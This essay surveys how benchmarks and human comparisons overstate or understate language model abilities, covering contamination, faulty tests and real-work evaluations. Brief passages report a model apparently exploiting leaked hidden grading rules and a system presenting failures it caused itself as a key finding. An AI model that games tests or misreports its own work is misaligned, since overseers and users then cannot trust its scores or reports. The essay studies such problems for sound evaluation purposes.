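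Observers can overestimate or underestimate a machine. Anthropomorphism means crediting an animal or machine with human qualities because its behaviour looks human. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the opposite mistake. Anthropocentric bias means judging language models by human standards without a good reason, and refusing to recognise an ability that differs from the human version. They point out that psychologists question whether good and bad results alike reflect a person's competence, while researchers who study language models nearly always question only the good ones.

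### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He could apparently do sums, tell the time, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Some observers suspected his trainer of passing him the answers, but Hans could perform without the trainer there, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

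The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans stopped tapping when he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression. The questioners gave this signal without knowing it, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

Ruling out cheating therefore didn't show that Hans could count. He had a real ability to read faces, which people mistook for arithmetic because he tapped out totals, as a person who could count but not speak might.

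People make the same mistake with language models because the models write as people do. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms was common and becoming more so. They think these terms carry assumptions, such as that researchers should test models on benchmarks written for people. Such tests rely on facts about people. For example, a child who correctly multiplies 347 by 862 has almost certainly learnt the method, because children don't memorise products that large, but a computer might have stored the answer.

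### Failures that mislead

Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model failed a test because it lacked the ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure.

In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man beside the cars holds are rusty", where each verb has to agree with a noun some distance away. People handled the difficult ones better than the models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. In 2023 he gave models a prompt containing a few examples, and the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of clauses than the people had faced. At least part of the original gap therefore came from a difference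 in preparation.

The required answer format can be another obstacle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests of whether a model can track a character's false belief, such as where someone will look for chocolate that was moved while they were away. A model that hasn't been further trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to an incorrect one.

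The amount of computation matters too. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars: "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps, but "glow sticks" after more. A researcher who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

The second kind of bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a success because the model achieved it in an unfamiliar way. Suppose a network learns a general method of addition that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf argue that it can still add, because the method works for new numbers, unlike a table of memorised sums. A related mistake is to demand more of machines than of people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that we credit individuals with general intelligence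 "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than current language models provide.

A defender of language models could abuse the idea of auxiliary oversight by blaming every failure on some obstacle. Researchers can test that explanation by removing the supposed obstacle, as Lampinen did, and seeing whether the model then succeeds.

### Mitchell's six principles

Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, because babies and animals, like AI systems, can't explain what they are thinking. She set out six principles in a 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and summarised them in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

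1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is in fact terrified, and a robot's smile is a programmed movement.
2. Doubt other people's explanations and your own, and run control experiments. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, but only in the scenes with the helper. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies had no preference. The first group's lead researcher disputed this, but a replication in 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.
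3. Vary the questions in ways that shouldn't matter. A 2023 study found that GPT-3 could match or beat people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then put the alphabet in a different order. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse.
4. Be curious about how a system gets its answers. Mitchell's group gave people and three leading models some simple grid puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models.
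5. Distinguish performance from competence. Babies under nine months don't search for a toy that someone has covered with a cloth, and Jean Piaget inferred that they don't know it still exists. They may know this but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements.
6. Analyse failures, and welcome negative results. Mitchell cites a study of GPT-4's errors, from which van Duijn and colleagues give some figures. The model decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. This suggests that it relied partly on guessing plausible text.

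Varying the questions can create a new obstacle. The 2023 study's researchers replied to Lewis and Mitchell that a reordered alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models of the time did badly without a programming tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. If counting was the problem, models with the tool should do about as well on the reordered alphabet as on the normal one. If they still do worse, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation is better.

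Some of the models' rules for the grid puzzles were wrong, though one wrong rule happened to produce the right grid. Other rules fitted every example but weren't what the designer had in mind. Counting these as inferior comes close to mechanistic chauvinism, unless they lead to wrong answers on further puzzles. A researcher could check this by adding a grid on which the model's rule and the designer's rule give different answers. Mitchell cares about the rules because they help people predict how a system will behave elsewhere.

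### Identical conditions can be unfair

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes that people and AI systems should do the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. This would have prevented the problem Lampinen found, and it is a sensible place to start.

A test can give both sides the same material and still suit one better than the other. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects to studies in which doctors and language models diagnose patients from written summaries. Another clinician has already examined the patient and decided what to write down, so the doctors being tested can't use much of their skill. This is a good objection to the claim that a model is a better doctor, but not to the claim that it diagnoses better from written summaries.

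Grid puzzles can instead put the models at a disadvantage. Mitchell reports that the models her group tested did badly when shown the grids as pictures and much better when given them as rows of numbers, a format most people would find baffling. A researcher who wants to compare reasoning should probably give each side the format it reads best, but an employer whose records are scanned drawings should test both sides on scanned drawings.

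The number of attempts matters as well. In *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), people had 120 seconds and up to four answers for each puzzle, and they found out after each answer whether it was wrong. In one part of the study they solved 92.3 per cent of the puzzles, but depending on the type of puzzle, 11 to 24 per cent of the correct answers came after at least one wrong one. Their success rate on the first answer was therefore probably between about 70 and 82 per cent. In general, someone who has a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt succeeds within *k* attempts with probability

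1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a person has a 60 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, four independent attempts raise the chance of solving it at least once to 97 per cent. A model given only one attempt would look much worse than people given four, even if it were equally good.

Researchers can't exactly match the time given to people and models, because models write far faster. They could roughly match spending instead, but they seldom do, and a score could mislead someone who doesn't know what it cost. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual programming challenges. Each would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while running an agent costs a few dollars at most. Recent models might do much better with a budget like the person's. By contrast, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on a set of ARC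 puzzles soon after the 2024 competition, the estimated cost was close to $5,000 a puzzle.

Tools raise a harder problem because they can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the test-taker can use the internet. They still favour testing an AI system with its built-in tools, since the parts are hard to separate and customers will use them together. They admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They say people should at least have the same tools as the AI system.

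### Who counts as "human", and under what conditions?

Studies differ in which tools they let people use. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 people worked on primary-school mathematics problems. They could use calculators but not AI, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage cheating. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants could search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. A model that outscored this second group might therefore have been compared partly with another model.

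People may use AI even when a test bans it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) trained a classifier to distinguish summaries by people from summaries by language models, then applied it to the work of people doing small paid tasks online. It concluded that machines were already producing a large share of such text. Researchers often recruit participants from among such workers, so some published human scores may partly reflect the abilities of machines.

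The choice of participants can also raise a human score. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school and reporting the percentage that an AI system outperforms. In practice, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* accepted only people with more than 50 completed online tasks and an approval rate above 99 per cent. The main study in *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* recruited 162 people, of whom 112 finished and 104 were included in the results. If the people who dropped out found the puzzles hardest, the final score of 90.5 per cent overstates how well the original group would have done. There are good reasons to exclude careless participants, but a model can't drop out, and its answers normally count even when they look careless.

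*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how much time they had and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the people's test and the AI system's, or explain why there was no human baseline.

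Few benchmark papers report enough detail to show whether their human comparison was fair. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers.

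They then measured how much such details matter. In their main experiment, people answered 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, too short for most eye movements, or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after the image. Every participant did all four combinations.

| Time with the image | When people read the question | Correct answers |
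|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues tested 20 models, of which 13 beat the human score in the first row but only six beat the one in the last row. So whether seven of the models beat people depended on details that most papers leave out. The two newest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, beat both scores.

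Even the last row understates what people can do. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95 per cent. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6 per cent under the most favourable conditions, barely better than guessing. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on the screen. A model that beat them on V* may have done so because it had a sharper picture, rather than because it understood the picture better.

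Missing details undermine claims that people are ahead as much as claims that machines are. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence that the language models of its time were superhuman, but added that flawed comparisons couldn't show people were still better either.

### One person, a panel or a whole society?

Even with matched conditions, someone has to decide who or what should take the test. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and biologist Jennifer Rodger argue that testing individuals leaves out most of human intelligence.

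One argument starts from the fact that nobody achieves much alone. Scientists depend on shared methods and on colleagues who check their work, and everyone depends on a language that earlier generations developed. Groups can outperform even their best members if they have diverse perspectives and coordinate well. According to this argument, AI systems process information in isolation and can't cooperate or negotiate meaning. The text they learn from also represents a narrow part of humanity, since about 80 per cent of online content is in ten languages. The argument's conclusion is that comparing AI with human intelligence as if the two were competing on the same terms is "a category error".

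Individual tests understate what people can do together. A participant working alone against a clock can't ask a colleague or come back to the problem after a night's sleep. The contrast with AI is weak, though, because language models learn from the writing of millions of people, so their answers also depend on a collective achievement. This makes a contest between one person and one model less equal.

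Agents also work together, sometimes in very large teams that divide up a problem and check one another's results. van Duijn and colleagues mention Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Language models failed to coordinate at first but played reasonably well once the software around them added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. A larger system can therefore have an ability that a single model lacks.

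Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's point about diversity is harder to answer. Suppose three people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 78 per cent of the time. If three equally accurate copies of one model always make the same errors, a vote will still be right only 70 per cent of the time. A team of agents may gain more from dividing the work than from pooling opinions, unless its members differ.

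The comparison is probably not a category error either. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that talk of AI surpassing human intelligence is hype *until* machines can take part in collective, embodied and ethical thinking. If machines could meet that condition, the comparison makes sense, and the disagreement is about what machines can do.

Whether an AI system outscores humans can depend on whether it is compared with one person or a group. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best AI system is far ahead of the average person but slightly behind the human panel, which gets credit for any puzzle that at least two of its members solve. A panel can score highly under this rule without exceptional members. If ten people each have a 60 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another, at least two will succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. The panel's score isn't a good measure of collective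 intelligence either, because a real team would also have to recognise which of its answers was right. Pooling the answers of ten different models in the same way would inflate the machines' score.

Humanity with all its tools cannot be AI's opponent in a test, because those tools include AI systems. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. But an employer who is thinking of replacing an analyst still has to make that comparison, and a fair one gives the analyst the usual software, a normal amount of time and colleagues to ask. Someone who claims that AI will surpass human science has to compare it with whole laboratories, including the AI systems that the scientists already use.

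## What does a benchmark score show about ability outside the test?

An employer who gives an analyst and an AI system a fair test learns how each did on that test. To decide who should do next month's work, the employer has to infer how each will do on tasks that neither has seen. People can overestimate a machine when they make this inference, even if every score is accurate.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides the inference from a benchmark score to ability outside the test into steps and lists what each step needs. For example, an accounting firm might be considering a model that got 90 per cent of 200 tax questions right.

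| Step | Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get about 90% of similar questions right | The questions played no part in building the model, they are a random sample of their kind, and there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tax tests | Scores hold up when the questions or the scoring rule change |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at giving tax advice | The questions cover the essentials of tax advice, and the scoring rewards good advice |
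| Decision | The firm should use it | The benefits outweigh the cost of errors, no group of clients suffers unfairly, and there is no wider harm |

The number of questions needed depends on how precise the claim has to be. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the margin of error is about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 4 percentage points here.

The claim that the model is good at tax advice depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the quality its designers say it measures. The firm might need only criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. If models with higher scores reliably make fewer mistakes in clients' tax returns, the firm can use the scores without deciding what it means to be good at tax advice.

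ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs, following the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a better guide to which model is best than to how often a model will be right.

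### An audit of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how well designers support the claims they make for their benchmarks. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
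| Compared the results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Experts dispute 47.8 per cent of the definitions, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition. The figure of 53.4 per cent is generous, because it includes papers whose designers only argued that their tasks resembled real ones. The lack of statistics matters most when scores are close. On a test of 200 questions, a model that scores 91 per cent could easily score lower than one that scores 88 per cent if both were tested again on new questions.

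These percentages are approximate. Pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

A benchmark may be valid even if its designers never checked, just as an untested thermometer may be accurate. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from the audit that many benchmarks are "largely useless". But anyone who relies on an unchecked benchmark is assuming that it is valid.

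### Why the bar exam may not work for a model

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success doesn't show that it can handle awkward numbers. People who do well in the competition can nearly always do longer sums, given time, so the setters don't need to check.

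The bar exam, which law graduates in most American states must pass before they can practise, relies on many more such facts about people. Branford and Kraft cite a Forbes report from March 2023 that GPT-4 had beaten 90 per cent of the people who take it. The exam tests legal knowledge, reading and written argument. A lawyer also has to notice what a client has left out, check whether a ruling still stands, and remember what the other side agreed to months earlier. Examiners can leave most of this out because people who have the tested abilities usually have these too, or learn them through legal training and supervised work.

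Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two ways a test can fail to measure its intended quality. It may leave out part of that quality, or the score may depend on something irrelevant, such as having seen the questions before. The bar exam can be reasonably free of both faults when law graduates take it, yet have both when a language model does. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with other researchers that nobody should simply apply human tests to language models.

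Abilities correlate in models as well as in people. In Zhu's study, a model's average on eleven benchmarks predicted most of the differences between models on a twelfth. But the abilities that correlate in models may not be the ones that correlate in people. GPT-5, for instance, had broad general knowledge but scored zero for storing long-term memories, a combination that is very rare in people. A model's exam result can therefore be good evidence of how it will do on other exams but poor evidence of how it would handle the parts of a lawyer's job that exams don't test.

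### Good studies that don't join up

The usual remedy is to add a second study closer to the real work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two sound studies may still fail to support the conclusion that people draw from them together. In his notation,

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁).

Here Warr(*C*) means there is enough evidence for the inference *C*, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ means making the two inferences one after the other.

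Sometimes the studies test different things, so good results in each don't show that the final work is reliable. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of legal questions when given the relevant documents, and lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool built on that model. The tool might still miss a decisive case on 20 per cent of requests without inventing anything. Because the lawyers were looking only for invented citations, a fifth of the final memos would be seriously wrong. The benchmark wouldn't have revealed this problem because it didn't test searching.

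Companies advertised that their legal research tools didn't invent material because they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues tested two of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found false or unsupported statements in more than 17 per cent of each tool's answers.

The inference can also fail when both studies cover the same systems and requests. The invented numbers below illustrate one of Reynolds's examples.

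| | Defective drafts per 100 | Caught by reviewers | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with the lower benchmark score | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| System with the higher benchmark score | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which system writes better drafts, but more defects remain in the stronger system's drafts after review, because its mistakes are rarer but harder to spot. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects overall, or 90 per cent. If they caught 90 per cent of each system's defects, 4 would remain for the weaker system and 1 for the stronger.

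Reynolds accepts that existing theories of validity can already accommodate this problem. He contributes a procedure for checking each link between studies, including whether the system, tasks, conditions, outcome and period match. He also points out that a firm can often skip the chain of studies by measuring defects in a sample of its own finished memos. The firm would then learn what it needs to know without showing that the model has a general ability to reason about law.

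In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) suggests that losses of validity multiply across the stages of a test. If a test of an agent keeps 70 per cent of the useful information when its designers generate the tasks, 80 per cent when they simulate the users and 75 per cent when they grade the results, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 per cent, overall. Caban rightly calls the model heuristic, since nobody can yet quantify all three stages, but it usefully shows how several modest flaws can combine into a serious one.

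### Questions the model has already seen

Test questions can enter training data when developers collect web pages that contain a benchmark's files. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that questions can enter through blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, or because a developer includes them on purpose. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrased or translated questions.

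*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, language models that have completed only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their official solutions, while DeepSeek's base model reproduced only 9 per cent. One copy from Baidu's model included the original's misspelling "examble".

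The researchers then recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for questions the model had reproduced. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

The lower figure doesn't measure ERNIE's true ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100 to 3.7 per cent, mostly because few problems were left to count. But the method finds only word-for-word copies, so it misses subtler exposure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

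### Training towards the test

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on tasks very similar to the test questions. One way to detect this is to change familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated such an experiment with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been altered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. Testing programmers who are new to both versions could check this.

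There were also signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had seen hidden grading rules. While solving tasks from another benchmark, it stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, although they weren't in its instructions or anything it had read while working. Its predecessor did so on one task. In an earlier study, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a lucky guess about how the task would be graded.

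Developers can also choose which results to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, note that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight selected benchmarks. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score could be genuine even though no single model had achieved them all.

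### Saturated and faulty tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Mantell and Stewart give the example of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Leading models had trouble winning it, but within six months they were winning more than nine games in ten at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent at that level but 17 per cent at the highest difficulty, where top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. Someone who saw only the results at basic difficulty could wrongly conclude that the model had caught up with the best players.

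*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination makes saturation worse. Easy questions are more likely to appear in training data, so most of the useful information comes from the few hard questions that weren't in that data. If some of those questions are faulty, the comparison between leading models may depend on the faults.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A program checks each solution by running tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out why, engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance for not using a function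 name that the problem never mentioned.

A model that solved everything except those 82 problems would score about 84 per cent, so a score well above that would suggest that the model remembered the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory.

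OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Broken tests made scores too low and copying made them too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

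Faulty grading can also give a system credit it hasn't earned. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for agents that found flawed tasks in seven. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Designers tend to prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check. In the audit by Bean and colleagues, 81.3 per cent of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a correct answer, and only 13.0 per cent used human ratings.

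This preference matters because models do worse on tasks that are harder to grade. On Epoch's office tasks, the leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results. An average that consists mostly of well-defined tasks will overstate how well a model does across both kinds of work.

### Scores that are too low

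A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and lets it act. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold altered results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. A researcher who used the weaker scaffold would have underestimated both models. Using the same scaffold for every model makes comparisons easier, but the scores may not show what each model can do with the best tools available.

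Test settings can change a model's score even on multiple-choice questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the configuration. Commonly used testing programs use different prompt wording and allow different amounts of randomness in the answers.

Small budgets may also lower scores, as with the WeirdML programming challenges. Simulated users can distort results in either direction. Caban cites a study in which simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

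A score that understates a model's ability can still be useful to a customer who will use the model with a poor scaffold and a small budget, because it predicts the performance that customer will get.

### Long tasks

Many benchmarks consist of short questions, while a job often involves many steps that depend on one another. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98 per cent per step, it completes a 50-step task only about 36 per cent of the time.

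| Reliability per step | Completes 50 steps without recovering from errors | Completes 50 steps if it repairs 80% of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 82% |
| 99% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99% |

Someone who expects a model with 98 per cent accuracy on short questions to finish 98 per cent of long tasks will badly overestimate it. People can also underestimate progress if they see only a one-point gain on a leaderboard. Raising a model's accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent at each step increases its completion rate on a 50-step task from 36 to 61 per cent, if it can't correct its mistakes. The ability to notice and repair mistakes matters even more, and a test of single answers doesn't measure it.

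Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent makes most of its mistakes on a few difficult tasks, it will complete more than 36 per cent of the tasks.

### Choosing among the leaders

A benchmark can predict performance well across all models and still be a poor way to choose between the best ones. Suppose benchmark scores correlate at 0.8 with performance in some job when researchers include everything from old, weak models to new, strong ones. A customer will consider only the leaders, whose scores might spread 0.3 times as widely. The formula that hiring researchers use to correct for range restriction also works in reverse. If the full correlation is *r* and the leaders' spread is *u* times the full spread, the correlation among the leaders is

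*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576) ≈ 0.37.

The formula assumes that an extra point on the benchmark goes with the same gain in performance among the top-scoring models as elsewhere, and that the other influences on performance vary as much among those models as among all models.

If scores and performance follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.8 between them means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models will do the job better about 80 per cent of the time. At 0.37 the figure is 62 per cent. The differences between the leading models are now small compared with everything else that affects performance, though the benchmark is no worse than before.

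A competition that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss shows how uncertain first place can be. In 2017, 160 teams submitted models to predict outcomes for American teenagers, such as their school grades. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, a model other than the original winner came first for grades more than half the time.

### When to trust an answer

A user can't tell from an average score, even a perfectly accurate one, which answers to trust. Language models do well on some tasks and fail on others that a person would consider similar, an unevenness often called jaggedness.

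Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and the planks between them sag more when the pylons are further apart. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the gaps gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap beneath them is

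0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If gaps of up to 6 metres are safe, the engineer's average makes the bridge look safe when most of it isn't. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but 80 per cent of the walk is still over the longer gaps.

The figures 5 and 6.8 differ because the engineer counts each gap once, however long it is. A benchmark would avoid this error if it sampled tasks in proportion to how often users meet them. Few benchmarks come close, since only 17.1 per cent of those in the audit drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks. Even if a benchmark gave the right average, the walker could not learn from it where the long gaps are.

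For the accountants, that information could matter more than the average. Two models might each answer 90 per cent of their questions correctly, but one makes its mistakes at random, while the other is always wrong about foreign pensions, which make up a tenth of the questions, and right about everything else. If a correct answer saves 10 minutes and an unnoticed error wastes 200, an accountant who relies on either model for every question loses an average of 11 minutes a question. But an accountant who knows about the second model's weakness can answer the pension questions without it and save an average of 9 minutes a question.

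People's abilities are uneven too, but long experience of other people makes their weaknesses easier to predict. A client can assume that an accountant who understands foreign pensions can also add up a column of figures. Users of a model have to find out where it is weak, and Gans shows that this can take a long time when there are many kinds of task and reliability changes sharply between them.

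Small changes can also affect which questions a model does badly on while barely changing its average score. Reynolds analyses an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, across 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average score typically changed by less than 1 percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly 7 points on average, some up and some down. Replacing a model with a newer version could have the same effect, so an accountant who has learnt to avoid asking about foreign pensions may have to test the new version, even if its benchmark score is identical.

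## How well do the highest-scoring systems do real work?

The accountants could also give the new version a week's work and have a partner check it. Several research groups have tried something similar, and the success rates they report for leading systems range from about 16 per cent to more than 80. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work they chose and what they counted as success.

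### Eleven tasks at a research institute

Epoch AI's office tests use 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results as it would grade an employee's, and would hand a task over to AI only if the AI scored 100 per cent. In October 2026 the top-scoring systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

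These systems reached that average by getting part of each task right, not by doing two-thirds of the tasks perfectly and failing the rest. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. For example, when Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have left anyone who relied on it worse off than if they had never run the experiment.

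Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design was easier to spot. It had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but crammed too much information into its graph, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart.

Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. With that task included at full marks, the leaders would have averaged about 68 per cent. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered gives Epoch a useful list of what its staff still have to do, but it also holds the score down as the systems improve. This affects how to interpret the November retest, in which Hong found that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the employee standard.

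Eleven tasks at one institute can't represent office work in general. The human standard is also based on expected rather than measured performance, and a capable new employee might need a round of corrections too.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on work that clients had already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work.

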